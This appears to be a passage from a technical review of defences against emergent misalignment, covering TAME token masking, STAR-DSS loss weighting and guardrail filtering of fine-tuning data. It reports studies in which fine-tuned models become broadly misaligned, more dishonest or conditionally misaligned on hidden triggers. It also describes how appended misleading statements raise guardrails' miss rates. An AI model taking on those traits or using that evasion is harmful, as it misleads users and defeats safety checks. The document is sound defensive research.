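The local score approximates the directional derivative at the original weights, and the total score is the whole change. The two scores rank tokens similarly (rank correlation 0.81). Masud and Parvez use the total score to choose which tokens to mask.

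The total score is the safety part of the TOSS score, with the damaged model used as the harmful model. TAME has no utility part, so its score reflects everything the fine-tune taught, including tone and format. Pang and colleagues keep the tokens that score highly on almost the same measure, because they trust the update. A high score therefore suggests harm only when the fine-tune is already known to be harmful, and even then the token may have taught something harmless.

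### Which tokens scored highly

A small share of the tokens accounts for much of the learning. In Llama, the top 1% of tokens hold 9.6% of the total positive score, the top 5% hold 32.4%, and the top 10% hold 50.5%. In a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on the same kind of advice, the top 5% hold 31.2%.

Some of this concentration follows from the formula. A loss can't fall below zero, so a token's total score can't exceed its loss under the original model. If the original model gave a token a probability of 0.9, that token can score at most 0.11. Fluent text contains many predictable tokens, and none of them can rank highly.

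Masud and Parvez sorted the tokens with word lists. Medical terms made up 2.9% of all tokens but only 0.44% of the total score of the top-scoring 1%. Words that express assurance, play down a risk or generalise made up 5.3% of all tokens and 12.9% of that score. Examples include "completely", "perfectly", "safe", "unnecessary", "just" and "all". The overall pattern was the same in Qwen. Masud and Parvez suggest that emergent misalignment may depend more on the answers' unwarranted certainty than on their flawed medical content.

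The numbers support a weaker claim, that words of certainty are over-represented in Llama's top 1% but far from dominant. About 87% of the score there belongs to tokens on neither the medical list nor the certainty list. The certainty list is also very broad. It includes "usually" and "generally", which normally soften a claim, and "not", "never" and "avoid", which are common in careful medical advice.

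Another possible explanation for the high scores of words of certainty is simply that the original model found them surprising. Scores do rise with surprisal (rank correlation 0.68). To control for this, Masud and Parvez divided the tokens into fifths by surprisal and compared words only within each fifth. If words of certainty make up 5% of the tokens in a fifth but 10% of its high-scoring tokens, their enrichment is 2. They also repeated the Llama analysis after subtracting each answer's average score, so that an answer whose tokens all became more probable would not dominate the results.

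| Tokens, by surprisal | Llama | Llama, answer average removed | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most predictable fifth | 1.76 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Second fifth | 1.03 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Middle fifth | 1.86 | 1.49 | 1.07 |
| Fourth fifth | 2.18 | 2.02 | 1.59 |
| Least predictable fifth | 2.02 | 2.01 | 1.59 |

The enrichment mostly remains in Llama. In Qwen the median is only 1.10, and it drops to 0.77 once the answer averages are removed, so Masud and Parvez limit their claim about certainty to Llama. The Qwen result is still partly positive, because only surprising tokens can have large scores and the enrichment in the two least predictable fifths is 1.59. But a pattern that depends this much on the model and the correction is weak support for a general explanation.

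### Confidence and falsehood

In bad advice, the confident word is often also the false one. For example, in "It is completely safe to double the dose", the word "safe" is on the certainty list and also makes the sentence false. A model that has learned that doubling the dose is dangerous will give "safe" a low probability there, so training can raise that probability a lot. We therefore can't tell from a high score for "safe" whether the tone or the falsehood matters.

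One can separate the effects of tone and factual error by keeping the tone fixed and changing the facts. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on right and wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Their instructions for writing both kinds of answer banned hedging. Training on the correct answers did not increase misalignment, so a confident style is not enough to cause it by itself. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% when the training data was mildly wrong to over 60% when it was most wrong.

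The same team then taught the model single false facts about current events, using two sets of training answers. One set came from a model told to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on that set, misalignment correlated closely (0.96) with how strongly a probe of the model's activations still favoured the true fact.

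These results don't rule out a narrower form of the certainty hypothesis, in which the damage comes from training a model to assert things that it represents as false. Overconfidence was one of the three traits that rose most in the models trained on wrong answers, along with dishonesty and machiavellianism. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't train on the same false claims with hedges added, which would test this directly. *Correct, Don't Delete* accidentally ran a similar test when it used a model to reword 685 pieces of bad medical advice without changing the claims. Some of the rewordings became more certain, with "often considered harmless" turning into "completely safe". The misalignment rate was 29.6%, compared with 28.5% for the original wording. That difference is within the noise, and only some of the rewordings had become more certain, so the result is weak evidence for or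 against the hypothesis.

Other evidence suggests that wording has some effect beyond the subject matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced features that control misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. It concluded that a related subject is not enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the response or phrasing typical of language models plays an important role. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) produced broad misalignment without model-written text, using chemistry answers that people had posted online. The most downvoted answers had a larger effect, but the most upvoted ones also caused some misalignment.

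### The masking test

Masud and Parvez used retraining to test whether the high-scoring tokens cause misalignment, since the scores alone don't show this. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the same 6,849 examples in three ways: with every response token in the loss, with the top-scoring 40% masked, and with a random 40% masked. The smaller model uses the same tokenizer as the 8B model, so the mask carried over exactly. They then repeated this with a 1.5B Qwen model, using scores from the 7B Qwen.

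Each model answered eight non-medical questions 100 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers (%) | Average alignment | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 95.2 | 87.9 |
| Llama, all tokens | 8.6 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| Llama, random 40% masked | 8.0 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama, top 40% masked | 0.4 | 93.5 | 87.4 |
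| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 95.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen, all tokens | 4.5 | 79.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen, random 40% masked | 6.4 | 78.8 | 71.9 |
| Qwen, top 40% masked | 0.1 | 95.5 | 91.6 |

Masking the top tokens greatly reduced misaligned answers, from 69 to 3 out of 800 in Llama and from 36 to 1 in Qwen. These are the reported 23-fold and 36-fold reductions, but the exact factors mean little, because three more misaligned answers from the masked Llama model would have halved its factor. The 95% confidence intervals for Llama, 3.0% to 14.9% with all tokens and 0.0% to 1.1% with the top tokens masked, don't overlap. But the team trained only one model per condition, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

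Eight questions are also a narrow basis for a claim about broad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues warn that rates from such small sets are sensitive to the choice of questions, judge and thresholds, and can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability.

Masud and Parvez's models were also small, which may have made misalignment easier to remove. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 models, the smallest with 4 billion parameters, on reckless medical advice and found a correlation of 0.90 between a model's size and how much its alignment declined. The 14-billion-parameter model in *Correct, Don't Delete* reached 28.5% after training on the same 6,849 bad answers mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. Masking might work as well on a model like that, but Masud and Parvez haven't tested one.

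It is encouraging that the masks worked at all on smaller models, since Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores work best on the model that produced them. The 8B and 1B models may assign low probability to many of the same tokens, which would make a mask based on the total score easy to transfer.

When all the answers are bad, a model can still learn the same thing from the tokens that random masking leaves, so the failure of random masking is less informative than it seems. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, deleting half of the bad answers lowered misalignment only from 28.5% to 26.3%, while replacing the same half with correct answers lowered it to 14.1%. The random mask shows that the number of masked tokens can't explain TAME's result, but not that the scores found anything more specific than the tokens the model had the most left to learn from.

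### Avoiding misalignment or learning less

The two masks removed equal numbers of tokens but very different amounts of loss. In a ten-token answer where four surprising tokens have a loss of 3 each and the other six have a loss of 0.2 each, masking the surprising tokens removes 91% of the total loss, while masking four tokens at random removes 40% on average. TAME averages the loss over the tokens that remain. In this example, that average is 1.32 with no mask and stays around 1.32 with a random mask, but it falls to 0.2 when the surprising tokens are masked. The optimizer may offset part of this difference by rescaling its steps. Even so, the model trained with the random mask gets nearly the same signal as one trained with no mask, while the model trained without the surprising tokens learns from text it could mostly predict already.

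The masked Llama model did learn less. Its perplexity on the 200 held-out bad answers was 12.5, compared with 6.3 for the ordinary fine-tune, so it gave the actual tokens about half the probability on average. For Qwen the figures were 14.4 and 5.8. Masud and Parvez argue that masking reduced learning of the confident wording much more than learning of medical content, as the perplexities for Llama show.

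| Type of token | All tokens trained | Random 40% masked | Top 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of certainty | 7.1 | 8.0 | 29.4 |
| Other words | 10.6 | 11.9 | 25.1 |
| Function words and punctuation | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Medical terms | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

This doesn't show that the model learned the bad advice without the tone. After a question about insulin, the word "insulin" is easy to predict in both good and bad answers. The error is in what the answer claims about insulin, and many of the words that make the claim, such as "safe" and "skip", are on the certainty list. Masud and Parvez had no judge rate the masked model's medical answers, and they don't give its perplexity before fine-tuning, so how much of the training it missed is unknown. The masked model's alignment and coherence were both close to the original model's, as one would expect if fine-tuning had barely changed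 it.

Masking low-probability tokens can have a similar effect without any safety signal. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) masked every token that the original model gave a probability below 0.4, about a quarter of the data. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B on programming problems reduced its performance on other tasks by an average of 34.7%. Masking cut that loss to 0.2% and the size of the weight update from 17.75 to 0.55.

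When Wu and colleagues used dropout and weight decay to produce an update of about the same size, performance on other tasks still fell by 11%, so a small update was not the whole explanation. However, they measured lost ability, and fine-tuning on programming hardly affected refusals with or without the mask. Random masking also prevented most of the loss of ability in their Gemma model, whereas it did not reduce misalignment in TAME. The comparison makes "learned less" a plausible explanation but doesn't prove it.

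Surprise and falsehood may also be connected. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) describes research on "confident conflicts", tokens to which the model assigns low probability while concentrating its probability on a few alternatives. Training on such a token overwrites a confident prediction. The "safe" in dangerous dosage advice could easily be one of these tokens, and masking it would remove a false claim, a word that expresses confidence and a large source of weight change.

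Studies of the training process also suggest that misalignment grows with learning. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment mostly increased as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on bad financial advice, and none gave much better alignment at a similar or lower loss. Schreiber and Goldstein, however, found that models trained on insecure code learned an average of 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. On medical advice, misalignment appeared early, and no stopping point kept 90% of the task without it. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, training on only the least influential 20% of examples also weakened the narrow behaviour, reducing bad advice within the training domain from about 95% to just under 80%.

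The masked model probably avoided misalignment largely because it learned little of the bad advice. A fairer comparison would use a random mask that removes as much loss, or an ordinary fine-tune stopped at the same held-out perplexity. If TAME still did better, that would be good evidence that its scores identify something specific to misalignment.

### What masking leaves in the input

Prompt tokens have no loss to mask, but the loss on the unmasked response tokens still changes how the model processes the prompt. A method that scores only response tokens can't show which parts of a prompt later bring out the misaligned behaviour.

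Jiachen Zhao and colleagues proposed the piggyback hypothesis in 2026. As Masud and Parvez summarise it, the model's representations of the input mediate emergent misalignment. Zhao's team examines input tokens at inference time, while TAME examines response tokens in the training data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues note that Zhao's approach can reduce misalignment from harmful datasets, though no one has tested it on their own false but harmless facts.

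Other studies also find that the input matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how close test prompts were to the training prompts in the original model's activations. In all twelve settings, the closer prompts produced more misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifts the representations of training and test prompts in similar directions, which could explain why training on one kind of question changes the answers to another.

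A few words in the prompt can greatly change how often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat. Misalignment on standard questions was below 0.4%, but it rose to 25% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings.

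Dubiński and colleagues found such hidden misalignment after three different interventions, but they didn't test loss masking. The eight questions in TAME were deliberately non-medical, so a masked model might still misbehave when a question resembles the medical training prompts. Asking the same questions in a medical context would be an easy check.

### When one can use the method

TAME needs a finished fine-tune that is already misaligned, so it can't screen a dataset before training. A developer would have to fine-tune a model, discover that it misbehaves, score the training tokens with the resulting update and then train again from the original model. The first model could be made only for scoring, and its mask could be used for other models with the same tokenizer. But if that first model doesn't become misaligned, its scores show only what it did learn.

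A bigger problem is that TAME might also mask useful data. Masud and Parvez didn't test it on a dataset that contains anything worth learning. Every answer in their dataset was bad, so the masked model lost nothing of value by failing to learn from them. A clinic's dataset might instead teach a model to write discharge notes in an unfamiliar format, with dangerous advice in a few of the notes. Every note would use the new format, so many of the highest-scoring tokens would probably be headings and abbreviations. Masking the top 40% could then remove much of the intended task.

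## Handling responses that mix safe and unsafe text

A guardrail model classifies the text itself, so it could look for the dangerous advice in those discharge notes without a damaged fine-tune. Developers usually run one on each complete training example and drop whatever it flags. Like a gradient screen that ranks whole examples, this filter must either keep a dangerous dose or discard the sound text around it.

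Mixed responses are probably common. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) had a language model label the sentences in 12,677 harmful answers to harmful requests, and it marked only 46.0% of the sentences as harmful.

### Why filtering whole answers fails

In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, Peng and colleagues tested how much the harmful answers that a filter misses reduce a model's safety. They ran the guardrail Granite Guardian-3.1-2B over PureBad, a dataset in which every answer is harmful, and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the 3% of answers the guardrail failed to flag. The resulting model answered 79.23% of AdvBench requests safely, compared with 3.27% after training on the whole dataset and 90.19% before fine-tuning.

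The team then appended a short misleading statement to every harmful answer without changing the rest. The guardrail's miss rate rose from 3% to 34%, and the AdvBench safety score after filtering fell to 14.81%. On HEx-PHI, the filtered model scored 3.63%, the same as a model trained on all the altered answers, even though the filter had removed about two-thirds of them.

A second statement worked better against the Llama Guard family. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers that each guardrail missed.

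| Guardrail | Original answers | First statement added | Second statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3 | 34 | 16 |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-8B | 3 | 22 | 13 |
| Granite Guardian-3.2-5B | 3 | 14 | 12 |
| Llama Guard-3-1B | 15 | 13 | 37 |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | 18 | 19 | 22 |

Using two guardrails from different families would help. If a developer dropped every answer that either Granite Guardian-3.1-2B or Llama Guard-3-1B flagged, at most 13% of the answers with the first statement would get through. An attacker could respond by adding both statements, a combination the team didn't report.

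The miss rate doesn't explain all of the damage. The second statement raised Llama Guard-3-8B's miss rate by only four points, yet the AdvBench score after filtering fell from 56.35% to 26.92%. The answers that got through may have been worse, or training on the statement itself may have done some harm.

These experiments show the harm from keeping a mixed response but not the loss from dropping one, because the added statements have no value as training data. The best evidence on that loss comes from pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared removing individual tokens about an unwanted subject with removing whole documents. When both methods reduced ability on the unwanted subject equally, removing tokens did less damage to the rest of what the model learned, at every scale of pretraining tested.

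### The STAR score

To judge the parts of a response separately, Peng and colleagues run the guardrail on partial responses. The result is the STAR score (safety trajectory assessment of response). After the first $t$ tokens of a response to prompt $x$, it is

$$s_t = \frac{e^{a_t}}{e^{a_t} + e^{b_t}} = \sigma(a_t - b_t)$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the guardrail's logits, its raw outputs before conversion to probabilities, for the words "safe" and "unsafe". The function $\sigma$ turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the logit for "unsafe" is 2.2 higher, the score is about 0.10, and if the logit for "safe" is 2.9 higher, it is about 0.95. To save time, the team computes a score after every five tokens and applies it to all five.

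Peng and colleagues interpret the score as the chance that a response will stay safe if it continues. This reads too much into the score, because the guardrail classifies only the text so far. In their demonstration, a response refuses a hacking request, then supplies a harmful script, then refuses again. The score rises during the first refusal, drops sharply at the script and rises again at the end. The guardrail's input still includes the script when the score recovers, so the second refusal must have raised it.

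This sensitivity to recent text is also why the misleading statements work against a filter. They affect STAR much less, because each score depends only on the text up to that point, so a statement at the end can't change the scores of the harmful tokens before it. The average score on the altered PureBad answers stayed near zero and rose only towards the end, while on GSM8K it stayed near 1 throughout.

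### The STAR-DSS loss

STAR-DSS (STAR-guided dynamic safety shaping) uses the scores to weight two terms in the training loss:

$$L = \sum_t \Big[ s_t \, \ell_t + \lambda (1 - s_t) \, D_t \Big]$$

The term $\ell_t$ is the ordinary loss, which trains the model to imitate the text. The term $D_t$ is the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the reference model at the same position, and the team sets $\lambda$ to 0.5. For example, an answer might give sound advice, a dangerous dose, and then more sound advice, with the three passages scoring 0.95, 0.10 and 0.80.

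| Passage | STAR score | Weight on imitation | Weight on the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| Dangerous dose | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 |
| More sound advice | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 |

The model still imitates the dangerous passage a little. One can estimate how much by looking at a single token to which the reference model gives probability $q$, and treating all the alternatives as one other token. If training could set the new probability $p$ freely, the loss would be lowest where

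$$p \log \frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)} = \frac{s}{\lambda(1-s)}$$

If $q$ is 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.22 in the dangerous passage, which gives a $p$ of about 0.12. In the last passage the right-hand side is 8, and $p$ is about 0.99. So the penalty greatly limits how far the model learns the dangerous token, but the token can still become six times as likely as before. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real training stops before it reaches this balance and all tokens share the same weights, but they show that the gap between a score of 0.10 and a score of zero matters.

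### Results on harmful data

In the main test, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on PureBad without the misleading statements. The table gives safety scores on both benchmarks and accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test.

| Method | HEx-PHI | AdvBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.45 | 90.19 | 47.54 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.85 | 3.27 | 47.18 |
| Early-token penalty | 35.76 | 51.54 | 46.52 |
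| Filtering | 56.36 | 79.23 | 47.26 |
| STAR-DSS | 72.12 | 89.42 | 47.34 |

STAR-DSS came close to the original model on both safety benchmarks. The paper's headline improvement of 20.41% over filtering is the average of two relative gains; the absolute gains are 15.8 and 10.2 percentage points. Qi and colleagues' early-token penalty, which concentrates on the first five tokens, did much better on Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which they had published settings. On that model, it scored 86.67% on HEx-PHI, compared with 96.36% for STAR-DSS and 97.27% for the original model.

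A wholly harmful dataset has nothing worth learning, so the ideal result is an unchanged model. Almost every passage scores near zero, which makes the KL penalty the main part of the loss. A KL penalty applied equally to every token might do just as well on this data, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The altered answers are a better test of passage-level scoring. With the first misleading statement at the end of each answer, STAR-DSS scored 70.91% on HEx-PHI and 84.62% on AdvBench, far above filtering. When each harmful answer had a safe-sounding opening instead, STAR-DSS scored 78.18% and 91.92%. The early-token penalty scored 5.76% and 0.96%, because the harmful text began after the tokens the penalty protects.

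Peng and colleagues also varied the number of tokens that share a score, using answers with a misleading ending and a $\lambda$ of 1.

| Benchmark | 1 token per score | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 86.92 | 82.88 | 84.23 | 81.54 |
| HEx-PHI | 73.64 | 70.60 | 68.48 | 65.15 |

Finer scoring seems to help only modestly. Each HEx-PHI score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the AdvBench scores don't fall steadily. The test also stops at 15 tokens. Testing a version with one score for the whole response would show how much of the benefit comes from scoring parts of the response separately and how much from using a weighted loss instead of a keep-or-drop decision.

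The choice of guardrail made less difference than one might expect. The results hardly support Peng and colleagues' claim that safety under STAR-DSS follows the guardrail's miss rate. Llama Guard-3-8B misses 18% of PureBad answers and gave the best AdvBench score, 90.19%, while Granite Guardian-3.1-8B misses 3% and gave the worst, 85.58%. A guardrail's miss rate on complete answers may be a poor guide to how well it scores partial ones.

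### Results on mixed tasks

Two further experiments combined harmful answers with GSM8K mathematics problems. In one, 5% of the training examples were harmful and the developer had no safety data. In the other, the dataset contained mathematics, harmful answers and trusted safe answers to harmful requests in the ratio 9:1:1.

| Training data | Method | HEx-PHI | AdvBench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
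| 5% harmful | Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.15 | 4.23 | 32.98 |
| 5% harmful | Early-token penalty | 3.03 | 0.96 | 12.36 |
| 5% harmful | Filtering | 41.82 | 55.19 | 34.65 |
| 5% harmful | STAR-DSS | 85.45 | 95.00 | 36.39 |
| 9:1:1 with safe answers | Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.94 | 89.50 | 34.95 |
| 9:1:1 with safe answers | Early-token penalty | 44.55 | 77.50 | 7.96 |
| 9:1:1 with safe answers | Filtering | 83.33 | 94.23 | 35.56 |
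| 9:1:1 with safe answers | STAR-DSS | 86.06 | 97.50 | 35.10 |

STAR-DSS did far better than filtering when no safety data was used. Adding safety data cut its lead to about three points, and filtering then did slightly better at mathematics. A developer who already has good refusal examples would therefore gain little from STAR-DSS on data like this.

The 85.45% score on HEx-PHI is puzzling because it is ten points higher than the original model's. A penalty that pulls the model back towards the original can't explain this by itself, and Peng and colleagues don't offer another reason.

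The dataset in these experiments is "mixed" because it contains both mathematics solutions and harmful responses, but each answer is one or the other. The results show that STAR-DSS can protect a model while it learns a useful task, but not that the model can learn the sound part of an answer without the dangerous part. The altered answers don't show this either, because their safe-sounding text teaches nothing useful.

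Two later papers from other teams compare their own defences with STAR-DSS. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests it on film-review classification and several other tasks, and *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests it mainly on mathematics. In the runs below, 10% of the training examples were harmful. The two papers use different classifiers to count unsafe outputs, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

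| Team and task | Model | Unsafe outputs, ordinary | Unsafe outputs, STAR-DSS | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, film reviews | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 1.2 | 92.4 | 85.8 |
| Zhang, film reviews | Mistral 7B | 49.4 | 7.4 | 95.2 | 60.8 |
| Zhang, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.3 | 1.7 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Liu, mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 27.6 | 16.8 | 64.7 | 57.1 |
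| Liu, mathematics | Gemma 2 9B | 27.3 | 10.0 | 77.0 | 80.2 |
| Liu, mathematics | Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3 | 20.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 |

STAR-DSS reduced unsafe outputs every time, though less on the Qwen model than on the others. Its effect on the intended task was much less predictable than the original paper suggests. On film reviews, Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 84.8% even when the data contained no harmful examples, so the loss can't come from suppressing harmful text. The guardrail may have given some ordinary reviews scores well below 1, which would limit what the model learned from them. BDS, a method that learns a weight for each whole example, averaged 1.7% unsafe outputs on the film-review task with an accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 1.5% and 85.5% for STAR-DSS. Teams often tune their own methods more carefully than their rivals', but these results are still evidence against the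 claim that STAR-DSS doesn't reduce ability.

### The safety bound

Peng and colleagues also derive a limit on how harmful a model can become:

$$\mathrm{Harm}(\theta) \le \mathrm{Harm}(\text{ref}) + \sqrt{2\varepsilon} + \delta$$

Harm is the probability that a model's response to a random prompt is harmful. The quantity $\varepsilon$ is the average KL divergence between the two models over whole responses, and $\delta$ is the guardrail's worst-case miss rate on a harmful chunk of text.

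The square-root term comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, harmfulness can rise by at most 20 percentage points plus $\delta$. If $\varepsilon$ is above 0.5, the term exceeds 1 and the bound no longer limits harmfulness. In the earlier example, where the model becomes as likely to open with "Sure" as with "I", $\varepsilon$ already reaches 0.51 on the first token.

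The proof of the $\delta$ term assumes that every harmful response contains at least one harmful chunk. This assumption fails when harm is spread over several passages that are each harmless alone. Because $\delta$ is a worst-case value, a single harmful chunk that always gets past the guardrail makes it equal to 1, whatever the average miss rate.

More importantly, the bound doesn't need $\delta$. Pinsker's inequality alone gives a tighter limit that holds for any fine-tuned model, with or without a guardrail. The only connection to STAR-DSS is a separate step arguing that a low training loss keeps $\varepsilon$ small:

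$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\text{expected training loss}}{\lambda \, \tau_{\min}}$$

Here $\tau_{\min}$ is the smallest value of $1 - s_t$ in the response. The training loss is multiplied by 40 if the safest passage scores 0.95, and by 2,000 if it scores 0.999. The multiplied loss also includes the ordinary loss on the safe passages, which is rarely close to zero.

The step also equates two different averages. The training loss averages divergence over the training answers, while $\varepsilon$ averages it over responses generated by the fine-tuned model. A model could stay close to the original on the training text and still drift on new prompts. The bound reasonably explains why staying close to a safe model helps, but it gives no practical guarantee for STAR-DSS.

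### Unsafe content and harmful effects

A guardrail scores text only by its content. Content often predicts the effect of training, since training on instructions for a crime makes a model more willing to give them, but not when harmless text weakens safety. The lists that He and colleagues used to weaken refusals would probably score close to 1, so STAR-DSS would train on them at almost full weight, with almost no KL penalty.

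*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) audits each dataset's content with Llama Guard, then separately measures the data's effect by fine-tuning a model on it and testing the model's safety. Before the model was trained on the paper's SafeOff data, which has benign target answers, almost all of its responses received the lowest harmfulness rating, 1. Afterwards they received ratings from 2 to 5, with a substantial share at 5. Although the result comes from a single training run, the change is large for data with benign answers.

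Research on subliminal learning, where a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's text even though the text doesn't seem to express it, gives more direct evidence about tokens. Schrodi and colleagues traced this effect to "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different biases would choose different next words, according to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). Training only on those tokens preserved the transfer, and masking them weakened it. Nothing in the meaning of such a token is unsafe, so there is nothing for a guardrail to flag.

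The newer paper measured how concentrated the signal is by comparing each token's probability under prompts that bias a model towards a trait with its probability under neutral prompts. Across 7,404 responses from a model biased towards malicious answers, the five tokens with the largest differences in each response accounted for an average of 71% of the total difference. For a preference for owls, the average was 67%. These percentages mean less for short responses, since five tokens would account for half the total in a ten-token response even if the differences were spread evenly.

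An attribution score can in principle find these tokens, but it is a noisy estimate for a particular model and target set, and it may miss openly dangerous text. A guardrail can detect such text without any information about the model in training, so it is probably the better tool for a mixed response that contains an obviously dangerous dose.

### How earlier text affects a token's score

Even as a judgement of content, a prefix score reflects all the text so far, not just the latest token. Suppose the dangerous dose in the fever answer comes before "Store the tablets in a dry place". When the guardrail scores the storage advice, the dose is still in its input, so the score may stay at 0.10. The model then learns little from a useful sentence. In the three-passage example, this would cut the imitation weight on the last passage from 0.80 to 0.10 and raise the KL weight from 0.10 to 0.45.

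Some guardrails learn from their training labels to treat everything after the first unsafe token as unsafe. One example is Stream Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, which classifies each token while a model is still writing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes labelling the token at which a response first becomes unsafe, and every later token, as unsafe. This suits a tool meant to stop a response early, but if applied to fine-tuning data, it would also mark all the sound advice after a dangerous dose as unsafe.

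To find that first token, the team let several language models continue from each partial response and flagged the latest token if at least 85% of the completed responses were unsafe or controversial. But a model may go on to write something harmful whatever the latest token is, so this test can flag a harmless token, which the team calls "false attribution of risk". To reduce these errors, they also required another model to judge the partial response unsafe without guessing what would come next.

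One could instead use the change in score from one passage to the next. In the example, the score falls by 0.85 when the dangerous passage begins and rises by 0.70 when it ends. The earlier text would then no longer count against the storage advice. But if the score stays at 0.10 through thirty tokens of dangerous instructions, only the first few tokens show a fall, and the rest look neutral.

### What ground truth would require

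To check any of these scores on mixed responses, researchers would need to know how much each passage contributes to the damage. They could measure this with the retraining comparison that defines a token's responsibility, but they would have to repeat it over several training runs because the differences are small. Passages also interact, so testing every combination of three passages takes eight training conditions. Each condition would have to mask the corresponding passages in many similar responses, because one response would barely change a model. The results would hold only for that model, dataset and measure of harm.

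None of the public datasets with fine-grained safety labels provides this. The largest with token labels is FineHarm, which Li, Sheng and colleagues built from 29,000 responses. A language model labelled each sentence, and a rule then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. In a sentence about a dangerous dose, this rule labels "tablets" harmful and "not" harmless, although removing a "not" can make medical advice dangerous.

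The team chose this rule after rejecting two alternatives. One was to ask a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. The other was to find tokens whose probability differed greatly between an uncensored model and its safety-trained version, which is close to what TOSS does. Neither gave labels the team considered reasonable when they checked the results by hand. This could mean that differences in probability are a poor guide to harm, or equally that the tokens that matter for training don't look harmful to a reader. Labels based on content can't show which explanation is right.

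Other datasets avoid labelling single tokens. The Qwen team found that people seldom agreed on token labels, so its annotators marked the first unsafe sentence. This gave 813 usable responses without visible reasoning. The StreamSafe dataset in *SentGuard* (2026) labels partial responses that end at sentence boundaries. StreamGuardBench, from *Kelp* (2025), uses labels from a language model that matched human judgements 97% of the time. These labels all describe content, so a method could match them perfectly and still miss the tokens that erode refusals.

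*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark for a different problem, so that the training documents responsible for an output are known in advance. It found that the key evidence is in a few tokens of a document, and that averaging over the whole text hides it. A similar benchmark for safety could insert dangerous passages at known places in otherwise sound answers. Researchers would then know where the unsafe content is, but they would still have to retrain to learn which tokens, in the passage or around it, erode safety behaviour.

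## Testing whether the flagged tokens cause the damage

An attribution score predicts the result of a training run that hasn't been done. Testing the prediction means masking the flagged tokens, retraining the reference model and checking whether it is safer than a model trained on every token. But the retrained model can be safer for reasons unrelated to the scores, since it may have learned less or the two runs may differ by chance.

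### Matched random masks

Before masking any tokens, it helps to check that the responses cause the harm. Domingues and colleagues paired all but one of their harmful datasets with a control that had the same prompts, subject and format but different answers. Training on the controls caused little misalignment, which suggests the answers were the cause. In one case, though, part of the shift may have come from training on code of any kind.

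The main test is to train the same model on the same data in the same order, once with the flagged mask and once with each of several random masks. Each random mask shares one property with the flagged mask.

| What the random mask matches | What it rules out if the flagged mask still does better |
|---|---|
| Number of masked tokens | Training on fewer tokens is enough to make the model safer |
| Surprisal under the reference model | Masking any equally unexpected tokens would work |
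| Position in the response | Masking any tokens near the start would work |
| Total loss removed during training | The model is safer because it had less to learn from |
| Number of masked tokens in each response | The scores found harmful responses but not the harmful tokens in them |

The surprisal and removed-loss masks differ because a token's surprisal under the reference model is its loss at the start of training, and that loss can change before the model trains on the token. A heading that opens every discharge note might start with a loss of 4 and fall to 0.1 within fifty steps, while a false claim that appears only once may still have a loss near 4 when the model reaches it. Matching removed loss therefore requires recording the loss on each token at the step where an ordinary run trains on it.

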